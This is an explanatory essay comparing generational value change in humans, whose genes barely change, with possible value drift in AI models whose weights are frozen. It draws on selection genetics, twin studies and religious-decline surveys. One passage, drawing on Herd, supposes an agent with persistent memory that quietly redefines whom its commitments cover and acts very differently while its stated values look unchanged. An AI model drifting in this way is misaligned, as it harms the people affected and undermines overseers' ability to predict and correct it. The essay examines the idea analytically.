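# Rapid value change between human generations with nearly unchanged genes, and what it suggests about AI models with frozen weights

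## The comparison between human generations and a model with frozen weights

Within two or three generations, people in many countries became less religious, more accepting of same-sex relations and less likely to marry and have children, while their genes hardly changed. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a precedent for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer usually stops adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it runs on, once the model is released. If human values changed this much while genes stayed nearly the same, then perhaps a released model could also come to act on new values without any change to its weights.

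Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Surveys record large changes in values within two or three generations.
2. The gene pool, the whole stock of gene variants in a population, hardly changed over the same period.
3. So inherited makeup does not by itself settle what people value.
4. So a model whose numbers stay fixed might also come to act on other values once its context, memory and company change.

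If the factual claims about surveys and the gene pool both hold, the conclusion about inherited makeup follows almost immediately. The conclusion about models is less direct because it depends on a likeness between a model's weights and a person's genes, and writers on AI dispute whether genes are the right comparison (an adult's brain is another candidate). The human record can show at most that a fixed inheritance leaves room for change. Only experiments on models can determine how much room a particular model has.

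### Genes and cohorts, weights and context

A person's genome is the complete set of DNA they receive at conception, and it stays the same for life apart from scattered copying errors. A generation is the time between the births of parents and the births of their children, about 25 to 30 years. Survey researchers mostly use a narrower unit, the birth cohort, which is the people born in the same span of years, such as 1950 to 1959, followed as a group through successive surveys. Environment is everything besides genes that acts on a person, including nutrition, parents, schooling, income and law. Much of it is culture, which Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd define very broadly as socially transmitted information, according to Peter Turchin's summary on his blog.

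A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program feeds the network a huge amount of text, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later training reinforces answers that human raters prefer or that score well on automatic checks. Frozen weights no longer change after release, so only the model's input can change what it does.

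That input is the context, meaning all the text a model has when it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A model can pick up a new task from the context alone. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) describes it as learning without any updates to the weights. The model loses what it learned this way when the session ends, unless the system has lasting memory, which consists of notes or records kept outside the weights and put back into the context in later sessions.

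Some kinds of AI memory leave a model's weights frozen, and others change them. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) lists three techniques that could let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) learn on the job. One condenses the state of a task so that it fits in the context, and another stores past inputs and outputs and retrieves the relevant ones. Neither changes the weights. The third, fine-tuning, trains the model further on new material, so its weights are no longer frozen.

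### Values, attitudes and behaviour

A value here means a lasting preference that guides many choices, such as caring about fairness or about obedience to God. An attitude is a view on one question, such as whether divorce is ever justified. Behaviour is what a person does. The three do not always match. For example, a couple may stay unmarried because they think little of marriage or because they cannot afford a home, and they are missing from the marriage register in either case.

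*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) borrows an example from negotiation theory in which two friends are choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food because they want something spicy, and the other asks for Italian because they want noodles. Their positions conflict, but a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Sarma and Hay use the example to suggest that conflicts of value between cultures may turn out to be conflicts of position. The same idea can be applied to generations. A grandmother who condemned cohabitation and a granddaughter who defends it may both care most about the security of children, and disagree about what provides it. If much of the recorded change is of this sort, surveys have measured a large change in attitudes and a smaller one in values, and the argument's opening claim, that values change rapidly between generations, is weaker than it looks. Sarma and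 Hay also divide human values into a mammalian core, human cognition and several millennia of culture, which allows the cultural part to change a great deal while the core stays the same.

### The notation

A compact way to write the human half of the comparison is

v = f(g, e)

where v stands for a person's values, g for the genes, e for the environment, and f for whatever process of growing up and living turns the two into values. Nobody can write f out. The formula only records that a trait is the joint product of genes and environment, as biologists hold for the traits of organisms generally. A fixed g settles v only if f ignores e. As soon as two environments produce different values from the same genes, v is free to change while g stands still.

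Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a reason to expect that f does not ignore e. Suppose a designer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree only by learning, and the designer cannot know before training where in the network that concept will be, so they cannot attach a value to it in advance. Turner argues that the genome is in the same position. It is in place before the brain has learned anything, so there are many values it cannot specify directly.

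The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *The heritability of human values*, answered the series of essays to which Turner's belongs with a critique from behaviour genetics, the field that estimates how far differences between people go with differences in their genes. Its central measure is heritability: the share of the differences between people in one population at one time that goes with genetic differences between them. High heritability looks at first like trouble for the claim that genes do not settle values, but the two are compatible, and a toy case shows why. Let f simply add its two inputs, so that v = g + e. Three people have g of 1, 2 and 3 and grow up where e is 0, so their v is 1, 2 and 3. Their three grandchildren happen to have the same g but grow up where e is 5, and their v is 6, 7 and 8. Within each generation every difference goes with the genes, and heritability is 100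 percent. The whole gap between the generations comes from the environment. Heritability therefore cannot tell anyone how far a population's average might move. (Nor does the toy case show that it can move without limit. A fixed g may still confine v to some range, and a record of two or three generations says little about where the range ends.)

For a model the corresponding formula is

a = f_w(c)

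where a is the model's action (usually the text it produces), c the context, and w the weights, written as a subscript because they stay the same from one request to the next. With w frozen, a can still change whenever c does. This is how a chatbot manages to answer different questions.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) make the closest published match between the two formulas in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, comparing a model's weights to an organism's genes and its context to a cue from the organism's surroundings. In their example, a water flea grows a protective helmet and spines only when it detects chemical traces of predators, so the same genes can yield two different bodies. They tested the comparison on small Transformers, the network design behind current language models. In one task, the model was given ten points on a wave-shaped curve and had to predict another. In the second,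 it was given two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third. They varied how often the underlying rule changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. At intervals, they gave the model a prompt built on a new rule and checked whether its answer fitted the prompt or the rule from training.

The models followed the prompt when the rule had kept changing and the examples were reliable. When the rule had stayed constant, they mostly relied on their weights, though in the character task with perfectly reliable examples they could still follow the prompt. So the trained weights determine how much a new context can change the model's behavior. A developer might in principle train a model so that context changes its behavior easily on some matters but not on others. However, the tasks did not involve values, so the results support the form of the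 comparison but don't show how large an effect to expect.

The two formulas also have different outputs, since one gives values and the other gives an action. A model can act differently in a different context without changing its values, just as the friend who wants noodles still wants them when she eats Italian food in one town and Thai food in the next. Value drift is a stronger claim, that there has been a lasting change, after release or after upbringing, in what a system or person acts to bring about. To test for it, one can split the context into a history h and a present request q, and check whether f_w(h, q) changes with h while q stays the same. Such a change is not enough to show drift, because a model that has read in h that a bridge is closed will plan another route, which is ordinary use of information. The change has to appear across many requests and go beyond what the facts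 in h would lead the unchanged model to do.

Herd's main example is one of these borderline cases. An agent with lasting memory might conclude, and store the conclusion, that the concept of "people" includes some animals or AIs. The wording of its commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest to people would not change, but the agent would act on it very differently. Herd compares this to a child who realises that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. By the definition above, the change is drift if it lasts, even if one could call it a new belief serving an old value. That distinction offers little comfort to anyone affected by the agent's actions. Herd presented the case as a conjecture. He cited signs of it in chatbots already in use, but he called them "noisy" and had not tried to reproduce them.

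### How surveys measure values

Nobody observes v directly, so researchers ask people questions, mostly about attitudes and sometimes about behaviour, and infer values from the pattern of answers. They do this in two main ways.

In a repeated cross-sectional survey, researchers ask a new random sample the same questions every year or every few years. The US General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, is mainly of this kind. Each sample represents the adult population of its time. Researchers can also follow a birth cohort, such as people born in the 1950s, because every round includes some of its members, though they are different individuals except by chance. In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. Only a panel shows directly that a given person changed her mind, but panels lose members over the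 years, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. The General Social Survey added short panels from 2006, with three interviews per person about two years apart.

A population's average view can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 percent of the older half of a population approve of something and 60 percent of the younger half do, for an average of 40 percent. Thirty years later, the older half has died, no one in the younger half has changed their mind, and 80 percent of a new cohort approve. The average is now 70 percent. Demographers call this cohort replacement, and they distinguish it from change within cohorts, in which adults change their views.

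The main source for comparing values between countries is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed samples in a growing number of countries in waves since 1981. Together with the European Values Study, which shares many of its questions, it had covered 117 countries or territories and over 638,000 respondents by 2020, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and the conventional family. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end prize personal autonomy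 and tend to tolerate ways of life unlike their own.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another on these axes since the early 1980s. It also reports that as populations grow richer, better educated and longer-lived, and have fewer children, their descendants become more secular and more self-expressive. As in the toy case, the order stays the same while the average moves. The World Values Survey calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression", a judgement about its worth that survey answers cannot establish. Prosperity is also not the only proposed explanation. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds it hard to see how selection among whole communities could have worked fast enough to drive recent changes in norms, and credits a good deal of them to activists within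 cultures. Both explanations place the cause outside the genes.

### Drift after release, or different training

Writers who agree that human values changed while genes stayed nearly the same can draw opposite lessons from it. On one reading, evolution trained humans, and the modern world is where they now operate. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies carried by relatives. Humans then encountered cities, schools and contraception, and began to want things that do little to spread their genes. Ku and colleagues compare genes to weights, which fits this reading, though they were writing about learning, not values. A whole human life then corresponds to the context, and the change in human values is a case of drift after release.

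In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that humans are in training all their lives, through reward and the correction of wrong predictions, rather than trained in one world and deployed in another. He describes people raised in ancestral and modern surroundings as different "training runs" of the same system on different material. He calculates that a brain making two updates a second goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. He sees culture as a way of giving the next generation better training data. If he is right, a generation with new values resembles a new model trained on new text, so it is evidence about the effects of training and very little evidence about a model whose weights no longer change.

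The disagreement is over where e belongs. In the drift reading, all of it belongs with c, while in Pope's it belongs with the process that sets w. Cohort replacement would fit Pope's reading better, since it means that the change came in with people who had a different upbringing. Change within cohorts would give more support to the drift reading, but it would not settle the matter, because an adult's brain keeps learning, unlike a model with frozen weights, and Pope counts that learning as training too.

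## How much the human gene pool changed over the same generations

The comparison assumes that genes barely changed while values did, whether the human record shows drift after release or merely the effect of different training. Geneticists can now check this using DNA from hundreds of thousands of people whose birth years and family sizes they know. They find small changes in the gene pool, and for several traits these ran opposite to the change in how people lived.

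### Selection in Britain, Iceland and the United States

Most human traits depend on thousands of gene variants with tiny effects. Researchers combine these variants into a polygenic score, a sum in which each variant is weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling. The weights come from genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the genome one by one. Researchers then rescale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

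*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) computed 33 such scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Several scores rose or fell steadily over 30 birth years, by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. If a score fell by that much, about 52 in every 100 people in the youngest group would be below the oldest group's average, instead of 50.

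Natural selection might explain these shifts, but so might emigration, or differences between the people who volunteer at different ages. The two researchers therefore also measured selection directly. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, and called the result relative lifetime reproductive success. Then they fitted a straight line:

relative success = α + β × score + error

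The slope β gives the expected average score of the next generation. Suppose half a population scores +1 and has 1.9 children each, while the other half scores −1 and has 2.1. The parents' average score is 0, but weighted by number of children it is (1.9 − 2.1)/4, or −0.05. A difference of 0.2 children between the two halves therefore lowers the average score by 5 percent of a standard deviation in one generation. The reason low scorers have more children doesn't matter, because selection requires only a correlation between score and number of children.

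In the British data, 23 of the 33 slopes were statistically significant after the researchers reweighted the volunteers to resemble the population they came from. Scores that go with higher earnings, more education and better health went with fewer children. Judging by how many siblings the respondents had, the same pattern held among their parents. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui favour an economic explanation, in which high earners lose more wages when they spend time on children. They thought it too early to say whether selection has much effect on the average of any trait.

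Icelandic data cover a longer run of birth years and include nearly complete family trees. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues computed a genetic score for schooling for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, but this overstates the decline because people with high scores tend to live longer. Those born early who were still alive to give DNA therefore had unusually high scores. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the average fell by 0.012 per decade.

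Kong and colleagues then reached a similar figure by a different route, from family sizes alone. Write a for the average number of children, c for the parents' average age at childbirth, and b and d for the amounts by which each of these changes when the score rises by one standard deviation. To a first approximation the average score then changes each year by

b/(ac) − d·ln(a/2)/c²

The first term accounts for high scorers having fewer children. The second accounts for their having children later, since in a growing population people who do so leave fewer descendants by any given date. Icelandic women had an average of 2.84 children at an average age of 27.5, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children and a delay of 0.46 years. For women, this gives a change of −0.00129 standard deviations a year. The figure for men is −0.00079, and the average of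 the two is about −0.010 per decade. Over the 80 birth years, the total decline is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, repeated the British analysis with 68 scores for 8,827 white Americans, most of them born between 1920 and 1960. They used siblings, children and grandchildren to cover three generations, and found that selection was in broadly the same direction throughout. Many of the scores changing fastest had moved in the opposite direction to the traits. Education, IQ, age at first birth, life expectancy and abstinence from smoking all rose in the late twentieth century, although selection favoured lower scores for them. Depressive symptoms and asthma, however, rose along with their scores. They concluded that environmental change has been a much stronger force than selection in recent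 history. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, had already cautioned against misinterpreting such results after an earlier American finding of selection against variants associated with more schooling.

The contrast is sharpest for IQ. By Kong and colleagues' highest estimate, the genetic trend in Iceland would lower scores by 0.3 points per decade. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade in the middle of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The environmental change was about ten times as large as the genetic one and in the opposite direction.

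### What the scores leave out

A polygenic score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait. The Icelandic score accounted for 3.74 percent of the differences in schooling, while Kong and colleagues assumed that all the relevant genes together account for about 30 percent. If the unmeasured variants affect family size in the same way as the measured ones, the estimated rate of change is proportional to the square root of the share explained. The square root of 30/3.74 is 2.8, which raises the Icelandic rate from 0.010 to 0.028 standard deviations per decade. They checked this rule with a weaker score that explained 2.52 percent, and the decline shrank by almost exactly the predicted amount. But both scores were built from the same kind of common variants, and rare variants could behave differently. A rare variant that damages health might reduce both schooling and the chance of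 having children, and selection against it would offset some of the decline.

A bigger gap for this argument is that hardly any of the scores concern values. The closest is the American set's score for religious attendance, which was not among the five for which Hugh-Jones and Edwards still found significant selection after correcting for multiple tests. Nobody has tracked a polygenic score for, say, approval of same-sex marriage across birth cohorts. The samples are also narrow, since the British and American analyses cover only people of European descent and the British one includes only people born before 1970. The studies mostly set aside immigration, which can change a country's gene pool faster than differences in family size can. However, immigration cannot explain a change in outlook among the descendants of people who already lived there.

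Records of family size without DNA are more complete but harder to interpret. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) uses the national population register for people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, on average 0.4 more than women with tertiary education. Among men born since the 1950s, the pattern reversed, and the best educated had the most children. Children inherit from both parents, so opposite pressures on mothers and fathers partly cancel out in the gene pool. The men's figures may be biased, because the register names a father only when the mother does, and less educated fathers may be missing more often.

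Such a register also doesn't directly measure genetic change. In Iceland, men with more schooling did not have fewer children, but men with higher genetic scores for schooling did. Kong and colleagues found that higher scores were still associated with smaller families after they adjusted for people's actual education.

### How strong selection would have to be

An older tool from animal breeding gets round the lack of scores for values, because it applies to any heritable trait, whichever variants lie behind it. Breeders write

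R = h²S

where S is the distance between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of their whole generation, h² is heritability, and R is the distance by which the offspring's average then moves. (Strictly, h² here counts only genetic effects that add up from parent to child, which make up most of the heritability of behavioural traits.) If a farmer breeds only from cows and bulls whose genes and upbringing put them 10 litres above the herd for milk yield, and heritability is 0.3, the daughters should give about 3 litres more than the herd did under the same conditions.

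To apply this to an opinion, suppose people's leanings on some question follow a bell curve, and everyone past a certain point says yes. When 10 percent say yes, that point is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and when 70 percent do, it is 0.52 below. So if the share saying yes rises from 10 to 70 percent and the point stays fixed, the average has moved 1.8 standard deviations.

A heritability of 0.4 is typical of twin studies of social attitudes. At that value, the selection differential S would have to be 1.8/0.4, or 4.5 standard deviations, for selection to produce the whole shift in one generation. Parents would average that far above the population mean only if about the most approving 1 in 100,000 people had children, which is about 500 people in a country of 50 million adults. If the change were spread over three generations, five people in six would still have to remain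 childless each time. Even with a heritability of 0.8, a one-generation change would require that only about the most approving 3 percent have children.

Selection as strong as researchers have found would hardly change survey results. Hugh-Jones and Edwards suggest that change in a polygenic score becomes substantive at 0.1 standard deviations per generation. To convert a genetic change into a change in the trait, they multiply it by the square root of heritability, which is 0.63 in this example. At that rate, an opinion held by 10 percent of people would be held by 11 percent after one generation and about 14 percent after three, so selection cannot have caused a rise to 70 percent.

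Selection would also have worked against two of the changes in this report, the decline in religion and the fall in birth rates. Religious people have more children on average, which favours whatever genetic variants incline people to religion. Variants that lead people to have fewer children become rarer, so selection cannot have brought birth rates down.

The gene pool has changed more over thousands of years. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration and mixture can change how common a variant is without selection, so they tested whether knowing when a person lived improved predictions of their variants based on relatedness to everyone else in the sample. They found 479 places in the genome where selection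 was more than 99 percent probable.

Polygenic scores for several complex traits shifted by roughly one standard deviation over ten thousand years. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74, the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. Most of the rise in the scores for schooling, income and intelligence tests came before about 2,000 years ago. As Akbari and colleagues acknowledge, we can learn little from these figures about what ancient people were like, since societies without writing had no schooling and the same variants may have mattered then for some other reason.

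The human gene pool is therefore not fixed, but the argument about values only requires it to stay nearly the same for about 75 years. With the same conversion as before, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in an opinion would take a genetic change of nearly 2.9 standard deviations. At one standard deviation per ten thousand years, that would take almost 30,000 years. At 0.028 standard deviations per decade, the fastest estimate for modern Iceland, it would still take about a thousand years. The Icelandic genetic score for schooling is also falling, whereas the ancient trend was upward.

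### Heritable differences and a moving average

Values can be heritable even though selection did little to change the gene pool. Geneticists usually illustrate this with a sack of mixed seed, half of it sown in rich soil and half in poor. Differences within each plot come from the seed, and the gap between the plots comes from the soil. If the gardener had used a different sack for each plot, heritability within the plots could have been just as high even though part of the gap was genetic. Heritability figures cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to compare the seed itself. Selection studies make the equivalent comparison for successive generations of one population, and they indicate that the genes were nearly the same.

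Evidence that values are heritable comes mostly from twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from genes. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4. The other 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation reflects shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children of one family alike. The remaining 0.4 of the variation between people reflects experiences the twins do not share and measurement error. The method overstates heritability if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude. It understates heritability if spouses resemble each other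 genetically, as religious couples may, because their fraternal twins then share more than half of the variants.

How much genes influence religiousness depends on age. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues reported on adult male twins who had rated how religious they were and, from memory, how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12 percent of the differences in adolescence and 44 percent in adulthood, while the share of the family environment fell from 56 percent to 18 percent. One weakness is that the adolescent figures depend on the memories of men who were about 33 on average. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues found a similar pattern for political attitudes, with little sign of genetic influence before adulthood and a sizeable influence among young adults who had left their parents' home.

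A likely reason is that teenagers go to church, or stay at home, largely because their parents do. Once they choose for themselves, their own temperament counts for more. Similarly, in societies where law and custom leave no choice about religion, genetic differences in inclination have little effect on behaviour, and they have more when the pressure lifts. Heritability could therefore rise during the same decades in which average behaviour changes most.

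Twin studies also cannot detect influences that affect a whole birth cohort equally. A new school system or a change in divorce law that affects every family in a country does not make some pairs of twins more alike than others, so it adds nothing to the genetic share of the variation, the family share or the remainder. A small figure for the shared environment means that differences between homes in the same society explain little of the variation among adults, but it is not evidence that growing up in a different decade would have made little difference.

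### Miller's case for heritable values

Geoffrey Miller draws on this research to argue that genes shape values much more thoroughly than Pope and Turner allow in their shard theory. According to shard theory, most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, and humans develop their values through learning, starting from a few crude reward circuits that genes put in place. Miller calls this a relatively "Blank Slate" view and presents several kinds of evidence against it.

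He cites a 2015 analysis that pooled twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, usually with a negligible contribution from the shared family environment. He says that every behavioural trait that varies between people and that researchers can measure reliably is somewhat heritable, including political, religious and moral outlooks. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood, whereas it ought to fall with age if genes only set up a few circuits before birth and learning did the rest. Genetic influences on voting or parenting appear only when people are old enough to vote or have children. Brain imaging also indicates that genetic differences are associated with differences in structure and connections across the whole cortex, including the parts that shard theory treats as starting out nearly random.

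Miller also rejects Turner's claim that the genome cannot specify values directly because it has no information about where in the brain a concept will form. He replies that genes do not locate a finished spine or retina either, yet evolution shaped both. Gene variants spread when they happen to build a slightly better organ, and nothing has to translate the finished organ back into DNA.

That reply explains how selection could have favoured genes that reliably lead to some value, but it does not show that genes lead there by any route other than learning. A variant that makes people a little more anxious, or fonder of company, could make them more likely to join a congregation in a country full of congregations, and this would appear in heritability estimates as a genetic influence on religiousness. In a mostly secular country, the same variant might make people more likely to join a choir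 or a political party. Miller's definition of values is also broader than the one used here and includes personality traits, addictions and mental disorders, so his average is weaker evidence about moral and religious outlook than its size suggests. One reader of his essay objected that a heritability above zero shows mainly that genes have some influence. Miller defends the measure's practical uses but did not offer a figure for how far a value could move in a new environment, and twin studies do not supply one.

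Miller's case does rule out concluding that genes hardly matter for values because values changed while genes did not. Within any one generation, genes matter a great deal. But his case is compatible with the claim that inherited makeup doesn't settle what people value, which he seems to accept. He imagines a future AI system that predicts a person's values from their genome, when the person's actual values are quite different. He suggests that either education has freed the person from their inherited leanings or a lifetime of propaganda has estranged them from those leanings. In both explanations, the environment has changed the person's values while their genes stayed the same.

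## Religious decline across generations

Although religious people have more children on average, younger adults in most countries are less religious than their elders. The sociologist David Voas has compared this decline, called secularisation, to the demographic transition, in which countries move from high to low birth and death rates. In his secular transition model, countries start at different dates, follow much the same course over about 200 years, and rarely turn back. *How religion declines around the world* (Hackett, 2025) reports that in the single decade from 2010 to 2020, the share of people who identify with a religion fell by 17 percentage points in both Australia and Chile, and by 13 in the United States.

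According to the model, the decline comes mostly from cohort replacement, in which each new cohort is a little less religious than the last, rather than from adults giving up their faith. If so, the change would come mainly from upbringing, which fits Quintin Pope's comparison of a new generation to a newly trained AI model.

### Younger and older adults in 111 countries

In *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, Stolz, de Graaf, Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested the model beyond the Western countries where earlier researchers had studied it. They used Pew Research Center surveys from 111 countries, conducted between 2008 and 2023. For each country, they measured the share of adults who attend services at least weekly, the share who call religion very important in their lives, and the share who name a religion as their own. Attendance is a behaviour, importance is the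 closest of the three to a value, and affiliation is a label people give themselves. Weekly services matter less in Buddhism and other East Asian traditions, so in that region the researchers instead counted anyone who said they go to a shrine, temple, church or monastery.

The researchers split each country's adults at age 40 and subtracted the younger group's percentage from the older group's. Most of the gaps were positive, meaning that the younger adults were less religious.

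To place countries along the transition, they combined the three percentages into a single score for how secular each country is. Countries that are high on one percentage tend to be high on the others, so one weighted combination (the first principal component) captured 88 percent of the variation. They then ranked the countries by this score and looked at which gaps were large at each point in the ranking.

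In very religious countries, the two age groups differ mainly in attendance. In Senegal, 78 percent of older adults attend weekly, 14 points more than younger adults, but almost everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important. In moderately religious countries, such as the United States, younger adults are lower on all three measures. In the most secular countries, attendance and importance are low at every age, and the remaining gap is in affiliation. In Denmark, 79 percent of older adults still name a religion, 26 points more than younger adults. Stolz and colleagues call this order the P-I-B sequence, for participation, importance and belonging. They explain it by the effort involved, because weekly worship takes time and energy while calling oneself a Lutheran takes almost none.

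They described each measure with an S-shaped curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − b)))

Here s is a country's secularity score, a sets how steeply the share falls, and b is the midpoint. When s equals b, the exponent is 0, so the share is half. They estimated separate midpoints for the two age groups, adjusting for continent, migration and government policy on religion.

| Measure | Midpoint, age 40 and over | Midpoint, under 40 |
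|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Calls religion very important | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Names a religion | 1.01 | 0.81 |

Younger adults have a lower midpoint on every measure, so their curve runs slightly ahead of older adults' curve. The curves are far apart only near the midpoint, where they are steep, and nearly meet where almost everyone or almost nobody takes part. Attendance has the lowest midpoint and affiliation the highest, so as countries become more secular, the age gap opens and closes first for attendance, then for importance and last for affiliation.

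This order partly reflects how demanding each measure is. Across the 111 countries, an average of 40 percent of adults attend weekly, 54 percent call religion very important and 88 percent name a religion, so a country reaches the halfway mark for attendance long before it does for affiliation. Stolz and colleagues found the same sequence when they tried other cut-offs for attendance and importance, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the cut-offs chosen. Other patterns were also possible. People could have left religion in one step, so that all three measures fell together, or kept going to services for the company long after they stopped caring about the creed.

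Repeating the analysis with 58 countries from the latest round of the World Values Survey and European Values Study gave the same sequence. The full sequence is clearest in traditionally Christian countries. Muslim-majority countries show only the first two steps, and none has become secular enough to reveal whether the third will follow.

A gap between age groups at one moment isn't necessarily a gap between generations. If people become more religious as they get older, Senegalese 30-year-olds may, by the time they are 60, attend services as often as their parents do now. Stolz and colleagues reply that ageing would then have to raise mainly attendance in very religious countries, all three measures in moderately religious ones, and mainly affiliation in secular ones, which they think nobody would seriously propose. But the limits at the top and bottom of the curves weaken this reply, because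 they would produce a similar pattern under either explanation. In a country where nearly everyone already names a religion, for example, ageing could not raise affiliation much. Only surveys from different years can separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for real differences between cohorts is stronger in Western countries than elsewhere.

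### Seventeen countries over forty years

Stolz and colleagues studied change over time in the 17 countries with at least five rounds of the values surveys between 1981 and 2022, including Argentina, India, Nigeria, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. Forty years is a small part of a process that Voas expects to take two centuries, so the researchers assumed that every country follows the same path at the same speed, and that a more religious country is at an earlier point on it. A forester could reconstruct how an oak grows in the same way, by measuring saplings, young trees and old trees for a few years each, if all oaks grow alike.

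The researchers replaced s in the formula with s/λ, where λ is a scaling factor that turns differences in secularity into positions on a shared timeline. They looked for the λ at which the 17 short records fitted best along one set of S-curves. The order was the same as before, and they estimated that the whole transition takes close to 250 years.

The fit was nearly perfect for countries such as Argentina and Australia, but South Africa became more religious on all three measures, and the affiliation curve fitted worst. The researchers recommend caution about this part of their work because they had to extend forty years of data to more than two centuries and assume that no change of state policy, nationalist conflict or independence movement would interrupt the process. They also say their assumption that the countries are at different stages of one shared path "could ultimately prove inaccurate".

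Europe's longer record fits this order. Religious attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century, the importance of religion followed, and affiliation started to drop in the 1960s. For most other regions, the evidence for the sequence still comes mainly from comparing countries, so the claim that Senegal is on the way to becoming like today's Denmark is a forecast.

### Why children might drop what their parents taught

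The model links the decline to modern institutions that have taken over some of religion's functions. In *The great religious decline* (2025), a University of Lausanne interview, Jörg Stolz gives the example of sick people who once went on pilgrimage and now see a doctor. Insurance and the welfare state likewise provide security that people used to pray for. This explains why adults might need religion less, but not why the change would show up in their children.

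For that step, Stolz and colleagues borrow the idea of credibility-enhancing displays from evolutionary anthropology. These are deeds that are hard to fake and that back up what a person professes. Nobody can see a god, so a child has to judge a religious claim partly by what believers do for its sake. Suppose a mother teaches her son to pray and also gives up every Sunday morning to go to church. He can see that she means it. When he has children he may teach them the same prayers, but by then he has a doctor, a pension and other plans for Sunday, and he rarely goes to church. Even if his belief is as firm as his mother's, his children don't see him give up his time for his faith, so they are less likely to believe what he teaches them.

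American parents do seem to have changed in this way. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of parents with children at home recall attending services at least monthly when they were growing up, but only 35 percent attend that often now. Some of the gap may come from faulty memories. Stolz and colleagues' evidence is also indirect, because they compared the behavior of adults of different ages instead of following parents and their children. They say they did not address what causes countries to become secular, although richer and better-educated countries are generally more secular.

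Stolz and colleagues expect people to justify each step away from religion as they take it. Someone who stops attending services can say religion still matters to them, someone who no longer finds it important can say they belong by tradition, and someone who gives up the label can say they have kept good values. If this is right, values could change a lot without any generation feeling it has broken with its parents.

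### Countries that don't fit

The clearest exceptions are the eastern post-communist countries, which have Orthodox or Muslim majorities. In Russia, Serbia and Tajikistan the gaps between age groups are small, and in Georgia, Azerbaijan and Albania younger adults are more religious than older ones. Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were also communist, but they have Catholic or Protestant traditions and fit the model fairly well.

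Stolz and colleagues argue that communist governments suppressed religion everywhere, but that only the eastern countries had a nationalist and religious revival after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the interview, Stolz says that the Orthodox Church was one of the few institutions still working during the crisis, and that the new states drew their legitimacy from it. The researchers acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also expect the revival to be temporary. Even if they are right, the revival shows that a new generation can be more religious than its parents when its surroundings change enough.

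In Israel, younger adults are about as religious as older ones. Many older secular Jews were migrants, including people from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of younger Israelis have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents, who have more children than secular Jews do. Higher birth rates among religious people can therefore offset secularisation, even where many people are secular.

Religion can decline even when religious couples have more children than secular couples. If half the couples in a country are religious and have 2.4 children each, while the other half are secular and have 1.6, then 60 percent of the next generation will have religious parents. If more than one in six of those children give up religion, after subtracting converts in the other direction, the religious share will still fall below half. In the United States, 80 percent of adults grew up Christian and 62 percent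 are Christian now, a net loss of more than one in five. The birth-rate advantage in the example would not have made up for that loss.

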